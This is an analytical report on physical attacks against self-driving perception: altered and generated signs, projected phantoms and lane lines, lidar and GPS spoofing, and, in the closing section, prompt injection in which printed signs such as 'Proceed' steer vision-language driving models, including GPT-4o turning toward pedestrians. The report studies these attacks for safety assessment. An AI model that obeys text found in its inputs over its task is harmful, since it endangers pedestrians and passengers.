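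Memory, by contrast, makes appearing attacks more likely to succeed. Zhao's group had published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. In single frames, on the model it was designed for, the hiding attack was about three times as effective as the appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6 percent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 percent. On models the attacks were not designed for, the figures are 64.2 and 12.4 percent. These results are calculated from measurements on research models, because Wang and colleagues did not try any appearing attacks on the four cars.

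Memory can't explain everything about the car tests, and differences between the detectors must account for a good part of the result. Car 1, which had no lasting memory, resisted all six altered stop signs. Car 2 did remember stop signs, yet it was the only car that any attack fooled. Its detector must therefore have missed the sign throughout the approach, which lasted up to 22 seconds at 5 mph.

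The slow speed may also have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are, because under the formula a slower car has more opportunities to detect and store the sign. Over a 50-metre approach, an attack that succeeds in 90 percent of one-second periods would hide the sign about 9 percent of the time at 5 mph and about 67 percent of the time at 30 mph. Nobody has tested this on a road at normal speed, where motion blur and vibration would also affect the camera.

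The measure may also overstate the car's resistance to attack, because it counts a stop sign as detected even if the car first reports it from 8 metres away. Even hard braking from 30 mph takes more than 10 metres. If the sign appears on the dashboard that late, the attack still counts as failed, but a car that has to stop without human help would overrun the line.

Altering one sign to look like another, as in the test that turned 35 into 85, is a separate case. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attack on a speed limit has to work in the last stretch before the sign. Otherwise, it has to work in the first stretch. Wang and colleagues left this case for later work.

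### Generated posters and edge patches

In late 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) addressed a gap in earlier research by testing appearing attacks on commercial systems. These attacks make software detect a sign where there is none. Ma, Wang and colleagues used a text-to-image model, which draws pictures from a written description, to produce posters that look like street art or advertising but that sign-recognition software reports as a traffic sign.

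The researchers drove two commercial cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the display. In 97 percent of runs, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there. The false sign was a 5 km/h speed limit on one car and a children-crossing warning on the other. The researchers cleared the car's memory between runs so that one success could not be counted again. They did not test stop signs on a real car, and they note that two systems and two sign types are a narrow basis for general claims.

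The stop-sign results come from research models and a simulator. In outdoor video, the stop-sign poster succeeded in 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine and 47.8 percent at night. In the simulator, a driving system stopped for the poster in all ten runs, and never for posters made with older methods. The system detected the older posters only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the car, but detected the new one from 30 metres. A single detection is enough to put a false sign in a car's memory, but the car can act on it only if the detection comes early enough.

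Ma and colleagues also tested why people and software read the same picture differently. They generated images of a stop sign with one feature missing and showed them to 100 volunteers and a recognition model. Without the lettering, people recognised a stop sign in 19 percent of images and the model in 82 percent. Without the octagonal shape, the figures were 35 and 62 percent. They concluded that people depend on the text, while models depend more on shape and colour. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the images had been optimised to trigger the model, which still reported a stop sign in 54 percent of cases when all the features under study were missing. But the posters clearly exploit a real difference, since the software responds to pictures that people ignore for lacking the right word.

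Filtering out such posters is difficult. Ma and colleagues tried three patch-removal defences. The strongest still let 44 percent of attacks through, and with it in place the system recognised only 4 percent of genuine signs.

Ji and colleagues tried to make hiding attacks less conspicuous by using patterns that keep to the edge of a sign and leave its main symbol clear. They report success rates of up to about 92 percent on digital images. For the physical test, they printed signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and cropped the photographs before giving them to the classifiers. The attack worked in 78.3 percent of cases on the model it was designed for, and in 43 to 52 percent on three others. Any misclassification counted as a success.

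The experiment did not involve a car or require a detector to find the sign in a scene. A sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 60-centimetre sign does from a little over 4 metres. At 30 mph a car covers those 4 metres in about a third of a second, and the attack was already weakening with distance. The experiment shows that an inconspicuous pattern can mislead a classifier at close range, but it did not test whether the pattern would hide a sign from a car.

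### Do altered signs matter in practice?

Sceptics can point out that a misread sign leads to a crash only if the car acts on it, the driver and the other safety systems fail to correct it, and someone is in the way. In McAfee's test, the car needed a particular generation of camera, a particular version of cruise control and a driver who double-tapped a lever, and the driver still had time to brake. The later tests on commercial cars recorded only what appeared on a display. Results with commercial cars also suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which make of car will come along has little chance of hiding a sign from it.

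Their best argument is that anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign down. That works on every make of car that relies on seeing the sign, and on many human drivers, so it is more effective than a sticker that might hide the sign from one model. The argument seems right, on the present evidence, for attacks that hide signs from cars with drivers.

The objection that an attacker could simply remove a sign is weaker against appearing attacks, which make a car see a sign that isn't there. An attacker could put up a stolen stop sign instead, but it would stop everybody, and local drivers would be likely to notice it. A poster that only software reads as a sign can make one car brake while the drivers behind it see no reason to. Ma and colleagues give the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road, where sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. A car might not brake that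 hard if its software checks whether a limit is plausible before obeying it, but their tests on real cars did not cover this.

Another reply is that copies of the same software tend to repeat the same error, so one flaw can affect many cars. The two attacks that worked on Car 2 worked on every run. This matters more for a robotaxi fleet, in which hundreds of cars may run identical software, than for general traffic, since the same attacks had no effect on the other three cars. A fleet's operator can correct every car quickly, but only after someone has found the cause.

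Finding the cause could take a while, which could help an attacker deny responsibility. An investigator will notice a missing sign and know what it means, but may overlook stickers that pass for graffiti because everyone can still read the sign. Ma and colleagues go further and argue that a poster resembling an advertisement breaks no traffic regulation. That is their own view of the law, but it is consistent with Iowa's statute on damaged signs, which covers only official traffic control devices.

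The disguise is far from perfect. Of 121 people asked about the posters, 21 percent thought they were looking at a real stop sign, and only 41 percent thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Unlike a forged radio signal, a poster also stays on the wall as evidence. But it is useful only if someone suspects it, and a police officer at the scene of a rear-end collision has no particular reason to suspect a picture of a panda.

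None of these experiments used a robotaxi, which may also have a stored map to compare with what its camera detects. Until somebody publishes such a test, a developer has no measured value for altered signs of *f*, the chance of failing to make a required stop when the sign is false. The 6.67 percent from the car park would be a poor substitute, because it averages the one car and sign that failed with four other cars and with attacks that an informed attacker would never choose. For that car and sign, the two successful patterns worked in all six runs.

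## Projected images, painted surfaces and forged sensor signals

Besides altering signs to mislead a car about the rules of the road, attackers can mislead it about its surroundings or its own position. The car may then brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, fail to detect a real one, or leave its lane because its position estimate is wrong. How these attacks work and how hard they are to carry out depend on how each sensor measures the world.

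### Pictures that a car brakes for

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called a picture without depth a "phantom" if a driver-assistance system treats it as a real object. They tested phantoms on two commercial systems, Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630, which responded with false warnings.

Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph, even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance, should have found nothing there. The researchers suspect that Tesla has a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a detection by the camera alone is enough to make the car brake. If they are right, letting the other sensors overrule the camera would prevent braking for phantoms, but it could also prevent braking for a real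 pedestrian whom the radar had missed.

The camera's detector reports a projection with the right outline and colours as a pedestrian because its training data included few or no projections labelled as fake.

The image can be brief. The team showed the Tesla a stop sign on a screen for between about 40 milliseconds and one second, and the car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. For a road test, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a stop sign into a McDonald's advertisement for half a second and played it on a television in the middle of a campus road. The Tesla, on Autopilot, stopped in the road. The project's web page gives the duration as 125 milliseconds. That figure probably belongs to the other system, Mobileye, because Kaspersky, a security company that reported on the research, gives 125 milliseconds for Mobileye and about 400 for Tesla.

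A driver could easily miss a stop sign shown for half a second in the corner of an advertisement. But the television in the test stood directly ahead of the car, where a real billboard would not be, and the projected pedestrian works only in poor light because sunlight and headlights wash it out. The tests also used Tesla hardware that is now several years old. However, cars that store detected signs, as three of the four in Wang and colleagues' tests did, might keep responding to a phantom sign after it disappears. *bAdvertisement* (2022) applied the idea to printed advertisements, using signs that human drivers wouldn't notice, much like the posters that Ma and colleagues later tested on real cars.

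Nassi's team also built a phantom detector that uses only the camera. Four small networks check an object's lighting, surface, surroundings and apparent depth, and a fifth combines their outputs. On the team's test images, the detector had a true-positive rate of 99.4 percent and no false positives. Those images came from night drives past projections on nine surfaces, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on screens or printed posters.

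### Lane lines made of light

A car can identify a projected pedestrian as fake because it has no depth. Real lane lines have no depth either, so a radar or ultrasonic sensor can't distinguish a projected line from a painted one. A lidar might, because it measures how strongly a surface reflects its pulses, and asphalt under a projected line still reflects them like asphalt rather than paint. A detailed map would also help, except at roadworks, where the real lines have moved.

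The trade publication Power Systems Design reports that the researchers who studied phantom attacks used projected markings to guide a Tesla's autopilot into the opposite lane. The article describes a projector carried by a drone. The researchers presented drones as a possible way to deliver such attacks, but local flight rules prevented them from using one in the pedestrian test.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) set up a projector beside a test track. The projector began casting false lane lines five seconds into each run and continued for the rest of an eight-second attack period. Unlike a brief phantom, the lines must last as long as the attacker wants to influence the steering.

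According to the paper, the false lines look authentic to people as well as to the camera. If they also do so on a real road, that gives some support to the argument that a human driver would have been fooled too, although oncoming headlights in the lane would warn a person. A fair comparison between human drivers and the car would require people to drive the same stretch.

### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, put a wall across a road and had it painted to look like the road continuing ahead. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through it at 40 mph, according to ZME Science. A Lexus with equipment from the lidar maker Luminar stopped. Futurism reports that the wall was styrofoam and that the Tesla also failed in simulated rain and fog.

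Headlines such as 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025) wrongly called the car self-driving. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, and the driver was responsible for stopping. The video compared two vehicles with different sensors and software, so it can't show how much of the difference in their results came from the lidar.

Lidar has a physical advantage here because its pulses bounce off the wall whatever is painted on it, and their travel time gives the distance directly. A camera has to infer the distance, but a moving camera can in principle detect the wall. The painting has the correct perspective from only one point, and as the camera approaches, the whole picture expands at the same rate, while the near and far parts of a real road expand at different rates. The software has to use that information, and Rober's test suggests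 that Autopilot either didn't or gave it too little weight.

Tesla's supporters objected that Rober had not used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's more advanced driver-assistance system. Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the test with it, and Carscoops, a motoring site, called the results both familiar and slightly different. Some difference is unsurprising because a new software version can change how a camera-only car interprets the same wall. But a few filmed runs can't establish a failure rate for either system. An attacker is also unlikely to use such a wall. A solid wall across a road is dangerous to anyone who doesn't see it, and a human driver would probably notice the edges of this one.

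Attackers could also exploit the dependence on viewpoint. An anamorphic image looks correct from one position and distorted from most others. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested such images in CARLA, a driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph. The images began to deceive object detectors once the car was within 10 metres and succeeded in every frame before it reached 7 metres. Images optimised for one detector also worked well against four others.

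*PHANTOM* presents the short range as an advantage for the attacker because the car has no time to recover, but the car also has little time to do anything wrong. At 50 mph a car covers 10 metres in less than half a second, and full braking would slow it by only about 8 mph in that time. At 20 mph it could stop within that distance. Such an image is therefore more of a threat in slow traffic, though these simulations do not show that it works on a car's real cameras.

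### Stripes and stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. The software finds the same point in both pictures and calculates

distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ shift between the pictures

The weak step is finding the same point in both pictures. The software compares a small area of one picture with areas at different shifts in the other and chooses the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why a regular pattern makes this matching unreliable. If the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, a shift that is wrong by any multiple of *s* matches about as well as the correct one.

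If the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If its surface has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit equally well, and they correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres. The car could brake too late if it chose 20, or brake for no reason if it chose 40.

The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (22 September 2026) describes tests in which Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An automated vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the same flaw in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models,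 using simulations and a real vehicle at the university's test facility. The study is due to be presented at a computer-security conference in November 2026. The release gives no success rates, speeds or distances.

Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. Ordinary safety testing should therefore also cover the problem, and developers can look for it on existing roads.

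It is less clear how small a pattern can be and still work. According to the release, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. But in an experiment in *DepthVanish*, simply repeating a pattern within a small patch had almost no effect, and the software estimated the patch's distance at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The two findings could both be right if a small pattern's effect depends heavily on its design, but the Florida team's measurements will have to show how reliably its version works.

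*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes another physical test, which used a ground robot with cameras at about the height of an SUV's roof. The robot approached two patches from 10 metres, stopped at 2 metres, and recorded about 144 image pairs. It had no lidar to measure the true distances, so the researchers used estimated distances as their reference. The robot collected the images for analysis, so the experiment tested the distance estimates but not whether a car would brake or swerve.

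Light can also cause a false match without a pattern. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two light sources to create glare in both cameras, so that the software could pair a spot in one picture with the wrong spot in the other and calculate a distance to an object that didn't exist. Depending on the arrangement, the false obstacle appeared nearer or farther than the lights. A driver would see the lights but have no reason to see an obstacle.

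### How a forged lidar return works

A lidar measures distance by timing a light pulse's trip out and back, and it records each echo as a point in its picture of the scene. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of delay adds about 15 centimetres to the measured distance. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the receiver can accept a forged pulse as a real echo because both arrive through the same channel. A forged pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo puts the point about 15 metres too close.

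Early attackers recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back. This could add points only farther away than the attacker's device, because relaying a pulse takes time. Later attackers predicted when the lidar would fire and could put false points closer to the car. But false points don't always make the software detect an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed several kinds of forged points into Baidu's Apollo software. None of the attempts produced a false obstacle, because the object detector didn't recognise the points as a vehicle.

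An attacker can hide an object by overwriting its real echoes with stronger light, which moves the object's points elsewhere or scatters them. The attacker doesn't need to fake a convincing shape, but must keep aiming at a small moving sensor until the car is too close to stop.

Many newer lidars make both kinds of attack harder. Some vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats an attacker who has to predict it. Others use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses with a particular spacing and ignores echoes without that spacing. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, not to resist attackers. Stronger fingerprints would need more laser power, so they could harm people's eyes or shorten the sensor's range.

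### Hiding a pedestrian at 60 km/h

Earlier physical tests of lidar spoofing reached at most 15 metres, and none involved a target approaching faster than 5 km/h, which left room to doubt that the attack would work outside the laboratory. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues have since built a roadside device that could follow a lidar on a car approaching at 60 km/h from about 110 metres away. They presented the work in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025.

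On a private road, a person drove the car past a pedestrian four times at each of six speeds. The pedestrian stood beside the lane for safety. The researchers ran the lidar data through object-detection software to see whether it found the pedestrian. With one recent lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96 percent of cases at every distance beyond 20 metres. Twenty metres is the car's braking distance at 60 km/h without reaction time, and half a second of reaction would add another 8 metres. Higher speeds didn't weaken the attack.

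The results for a lidar with pulse fingerprinting need more caution. Sato's team reports how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack, which makes it possible to work out how often it missed him anyway:

| Distance to pedestrian | Recent lidar: missed without attack | Recent lidar: attack success at 60 km/h | Lidar with fingerprinting: missed without attack | Lidar with fingerprinting: attack success at 60 km/h |
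|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in attack success to 50 percent at 20 to 30 metres to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal. But if attack success means that the software missed the pedestrian, it missed him just as often at that range with no attack. On this evidence, the attack on the fingerprinted lidar clearly worked beyond 30 metres, but its effect closer to the car is uncertain. The attack could still matter, because a car that first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres has much less room to stop than one that detects him at 70.

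The team also made an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern detect a false wall in front of the moving car. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack added about 1,000 points on average. The team notes that a false obstacle might cause hard braking even if it lasted only a few scans, so this attack does not have to last as long as one that hides a real obstacle.

A human drove in both high-speed tests, so the team could not observe how an ADS would respond. The team also tested a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open driving-software platform, but at much lower speeds. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. These tests covered the full sequence from the forged signal to the vehicle's movement. However, they used a lidar-based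 detector, and the researchers acknowledge that a company such as Waymo may have its own defences.

The claim that the attack would work on a robotaxi at normal speed is therefore still an inference from two separate experiments. Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn against combining such results too readily in a 2025 survey, also titled *SoK* but distinct from the 2022 paper. Other sensors or later software may correct the error. It also remains difficult to make a modern lidar detect a false object less than 5 metres from the car, where it would cause an immediate stop.

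But Zhang's team also describes an easier attack, which doesn't require the attacker to create an object close to the car. The attacker instead creates a moving object at a medium distance. The car's software would track it, predict that it was about to cross the car's path, and brake hard. The attack would therefore exploit the prediction stage that helps the car avoid real collisions.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated in *PhantomLiDAR* whether electromagnetic interference, rather than a laser, could alter a lidar's output. Fingerprinting checks light pulses, so developers can't assume that it also protects the electronics behind the receiver. This makes it hard to accept Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri's view in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that industry practice against lidar and satellite attacks is already relatively mature. It may be mature compared with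 practice against camera attacks, but the features that now hinder lidar attacks were designed for another purpose.

### A slow drift in position

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals, and civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin. A nearby transmitter can therefore send stronger false signals and control the position the receiver reports. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, lists forged position messages as a threat. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards.

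An ADS rarely relies on satellites alone. It also matches lidar scans against a stored map and measures its own acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, blends these sources. In a version with one dimension, it updates the position by

new position = old position + K × (measured position − old position)

where K = P / (P + R). Here *P* is the uncertainty of the current estimate and *R* that of the measurement, both expressed as variances. A measurement gets more weight when the filter's own estimate is uncertain. The filter also discards a measurement as an outlier if it is too far from the current estimate, typically when the gap exceeds 1.96 × √(P + R).

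Together the two rules stop most forgeries. If the estimate and the satellite measurement each have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the filter rejects any satellite measurement more than 14 centimetres from the estimate, and an accepted forgery can move the estimate by at most 7 centimetres. The next lidar measurements then correct the estimate. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 20 centimetres, the rejection limit rises to 40 centimetres and the satellite measurement's weight to 94 percent, so one forgery can move the estimate by 38 centimetres.

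Shen and colleagues examined how far forged satellite positions could mislead the positioning software from Baidu's Apollo, which was already running in robotaxis in China. They searched ten-second stretches of a recorded drive for the largest error an attack could cause. In 76 percent of the stretches, the largest sideways error was less than the 0.9 metres that would take a car off a local road. In 14 percent, it was more than 2 metres. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres.

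In the vulnerable stretches, the error grew exponentially. Both the filter's estimate and its lidar positioning had become relatively uncertain, so the filter gave the forged positions more weight. Eventually the estimate was so far off that the outlier test, which normally protects the car from a bad source, began to reject the accurate lidar positions that would have corrected it. Shen's team called this a take-over effect.

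FusionRipper, an attack built on this finding, starts with small errors to find when the filter is vulnerable, then increases them quickly. The car steers in the opposite direction to the error, so if the forged signal makes it appear too far right, it steers left.

On six recorded drives, FusionRipper caused enough error to send a car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 percent. Each attempt could last up to two minutes, and successful ones took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures assume the best attack settings for each recording. When a more practical method chose the settings, the average success rates were 84.2 percent for leaving the road and 80.7 percent for entering the oncoming lane.

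The researchers tested the attack by feeding forged positions into the software along with recorded sensor data, not by attacking a moving car. They estimated that the car's steering corrections would change the success rates by less than 4 percent. A real attacker would have to follow the car and track its position accurately. The paper claims that perception couldn't prevent such a crash, but it assumes that the car uses perception only to detect obstacles. A car that also compares its position with the lane lines and kerbs it can see could notice the error.

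The attack in Shen's experiments left the lidar positions unaltered and succeeded by getting the filter to ignore them. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) attacked the lidar positions themselves. They forged laser returns so that the scan no longer matched the map correctly, causing errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical lane, in three popular positioning methods. They tested real ground vehicles, which makes the evidence more direct than Shen's. But adding a satellite receiver to a system that uses lidar alone might correct such an error, and attacking both sources at once would require both sets of equipment.

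### Comparing the attacks

The measurements come from very different settings, and the higher success rates don't always belong to the more realistic tests.

| Attack | Equipment and access | Duration | What a human driver would notice | Where researchers or others showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom person or sign | Projector or screen in the camera's view | About 0.4 seconds for a sign on a Tesla | The image, unless it is brief | Driver assistance, on closed roads |
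| Projected lane lines | Projector with a clear path to the road | As long as the car should follow them | The lines, but possibly not that they are false | Driver assistance; research vehicles on a track |
| Painted wall | Large panel across the road | Until the car stops or hits it | Probably the wall | Driver assistance, in filmed tests |
| Repeating pattern for stereo cameras | Visible pattern on an object | Not yet published | The pattern, and the object at its true distance | Simulation; automated vehicle at a test facility |
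| Hiding an object from lidar | Costly laser equipment with a clear line to the sensor | Most of the approach | The object, but not the infrared laser | Human-driven car at 60 km/h; research ADS at 5 km/h |
| False object for lidar | The same, with knowledge of the scanning pattern | Possibly a few scans | An empty road | Human-driven car at 60 km/h; research ADS at 15 km/h |
| False satellite position | Radio transmitter following the car | Up to two minutes | The car drifting, but not the signal | ADS software with recorded sensor data |
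| False lidar position | Laser equipment with a clear line to the sensor | Not comparable | An unchanged road | Research ground vehicles |

The evidence about robotaxis is weakest for the cheapest attacks. Phantom images need only a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment, according to Nassi's team, but the published tests were on driver-assistance systems. Lidar attacks have been demonstrated on a working automated driving system, but only at walking or jogging speed. No published experiment in this group shows a robotaxi in service leaving its lane or hitting someone.

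As with altered signs, a person who wants to injure someone has easier methods, such as throwing a rock. Sato's team replies that an attacker might prefer to discredit the technology. A car that stops for an invisible wall looks defective to onlookers, even if nobody is hurt.

In most of these attacks, an attentive person looking through the windscreen would see that the car was wrong. A driver using driver assistance can then intervene, but a passenger in the back of a robotaxi cannot steer.

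These attacks would also be hard to investigate, because a projection or a laser, unlike a sticker or a poster, leaves nothing at the roadside. A camera recording could still show a projected pedestrian, and scattered points in a raw lidar scan could reveal interference, but only if the operator has kept this data. A log of only the objects the software detected would show an empty road where a pedestrian hidden by the laser had been standing.

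## Printed commands that language-model drivers obey

The sign recognisers tested in commercial cars choose from a fixed list of signs, so an altered sign can only make them miss it or report a wrong one. Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which takes pictures and typed text as input and produces text. Such a model can read any words in view, including a stranger's placard that says "Proceed", and may treat them as an instruction. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows text that it should treat only as information.

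Developers want driving models that can read because no set of training examples covers every situation on the road. A model with general knowledge may correctly interpret a handwritten detour notice even if nobody wrote a rule for it. DriveLM, a research system, puts a series of questions about six camera images to a vision-language model and uses the answers to choose an action such as braking or turning left. Vision-language-action models also produce the car's path or controls. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists dozens of driving systems built on language models, including LINGO-2 from the British company Wayve.

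In these systems, the same model processes the developer's questions and the words on a placard, and nothing in a picture shows who put the words there. The model has to obey some of the text in the scene and disregard the rest, but it has no reliable way to tell which is which. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem "trust boundary confusion".

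### The CHAI experiments

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University measured how often a readable sign could control such a system's decisions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, on three tasks. In the first, based on DriveLM, the model chose an action for a car in city traffic. In the second, it chose between an empty roof and a crowded one for a drone's emergency landing. In the third, based on the tracking system CloudTrack, it searched for a particular police car from the air.

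The researchers assumed that an attacker can't touch the vehicle or look inside the model, but knows the prompts the system sends to the model and can test attacks on the model beforehand. These assumptions are realistic for GPT-4o, which anyone can query over the internet, but less realistic for a carmaker's private model.

Holding up a sign often failed. In one example, DriveLM still stopped for pedestrians when a sign said "Proceed", but obeyed the same word in different colours. The researchers therefore searched for effective phrases and colours in two stages. In the first, another language model proposed short phrases, using feedback on which had worked to propose more, until it had a list of ten. In the second, an optimisation program tried combinations of phrase and colour, concentrating on those that succeeded most often. Each sign had to work on a set of pictures, because an attacker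 can't know exactly what the camera will see.

The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task and model | New pictures, no sign | New pictures, with sign | Pictures used to design the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
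| Aerial tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Aerial tracking, InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives different figures, 68.1 percent for drone landing and 95.5 percent for tracking. The paper's introduction also gives 95.5 percent for tracking, although its results table has 92.0 and 92.5. The higher tracking figure and the lower landing figure may come from an earlier version.

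InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the new driving pictures even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's greater success on GPT-4o to that model's better text recognition. If they are right, models that read text better will also be easier to command, unless their developers prevent it.

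In one driving example, GPT-4o first braked at a crossing where people were walking. With the sign in view, it turned left instead, and its explanation was that the turn followed the traffic signals. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand the command.

A human driver who reads "Proceed" on a stranger's placard still sees the pedestrians ahead and waits, so the developer of a car that obeyed the placard could not argue that a human would have been fooled too. That argument would be stronger if the attacker wore a road worker's jacket and the way ahead looked clear.

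### A robot car in a hallway

The team also printed its signs and tested them with a small robot car. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. With GPT-4o, the share of answers in favor of going ahead rose from 4.3 percent without a sign to 87.8 percent with a sign on the second robot and 92.5 percent with a sign to one side. With InternVL, the share rose from 17.4 percent to 54.3 and 42.1 percent, respectively. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

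These percentages come from photographs taken by the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, so they measure wrong commands, not collisions. The driving figures in the table are less realistic, because the researchers inserted the signs digitally into still pictures from a public dataset. They used little more than a hundred pictures across all three tasks. Only the drone-landing task included a simulation in which the model's answers controlled the vehicle from moment to moment, and the sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92 percent of those runs. No test involved a production vehicle, so the 82 percent is not a value for *f*, the failure rate at false signs.

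The researchers don't fully explain why colour matters. They conclude that wording matters more than appearance, but the balance varies with the task. With GPT-4o, signs in plain colours succeeded 86.5 percent of the time in tracking, compared with 92.0 percent for fully optimised signs. In landing, the figures were 25.5 and 72.8 percent. The plain-colour tests seem to have used every phrase on the list, so part of the improvement may come from choosing the best phrase. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, link the success of such attacks to how closely a model's internal representations of picture and text match. They also rule out a single defence for all models because the models they tested differed so much. A developer who changes models would therefore need to repeat the tests.

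### Would it work on a car in service?

*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports Mobileye's reply that the attack would be a concern only for a system that relied solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. It also cites an unnamed source at a self-driving company, who said that no production car's behaviour yet depended on a vision-language model alone. Both statements date from February 2026, and neither covers how much influence such a model has when it is one part of a larger system.

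Mobileye combines several models with fixed safety rules and uses majority votes for some decisions. In its example, the car brakes if at least two of its camera, radar and lidar indicate that it should. A vote like this would help against a sign that tells a car to drive into pedestrians, because radar and lidar detect obstacles regardless of the sign. But it would do little to stop a car from turning the wrong way into an empty one-way street, where there are no obstacles to detect.

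The company also uses data from other vehicles and gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored. However, a lawful sign that a road crew put up ten minutes ago also has no record of drivers obeying it, so the first cars to arrive must decide whether to follow it without that data.

Later research suggests that newer models are still vulnerable. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports attacks that adapt to the target model's responses. With no defence in place, they succeeded 47 percent of the time against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and 85 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the tests did not involve driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading printed words reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percent.

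Text may help an attacker even if the model doesn't obey it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for longer than it should. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres for every second of delay.

### Why ignoring text is no remedy

Removing all written instructions from the picture before the model sees it is the simplest defence, but on a road it would also remove lawful ones. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes three kinds of temporary speed sign at roadworks: ordinary printed signs, LED signs that show a number, and message boards that may rotate through several texts. A car also has to understand a police notice at a closed road, and UN rules will require it to follow instructions from police and road workers.

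Chang and colleagues tested whether a blanket filter also blocks legitimate notices, using GPT-4o in an image-editing program. They added misleading commands to some pictures and legitimate notices, such as a copyright warning, to others. Without a defence, the program followed 7.8 percent of the plain misleading commands and 55.9 percent of the legitimate notices. The filter reduced both figures to zero.

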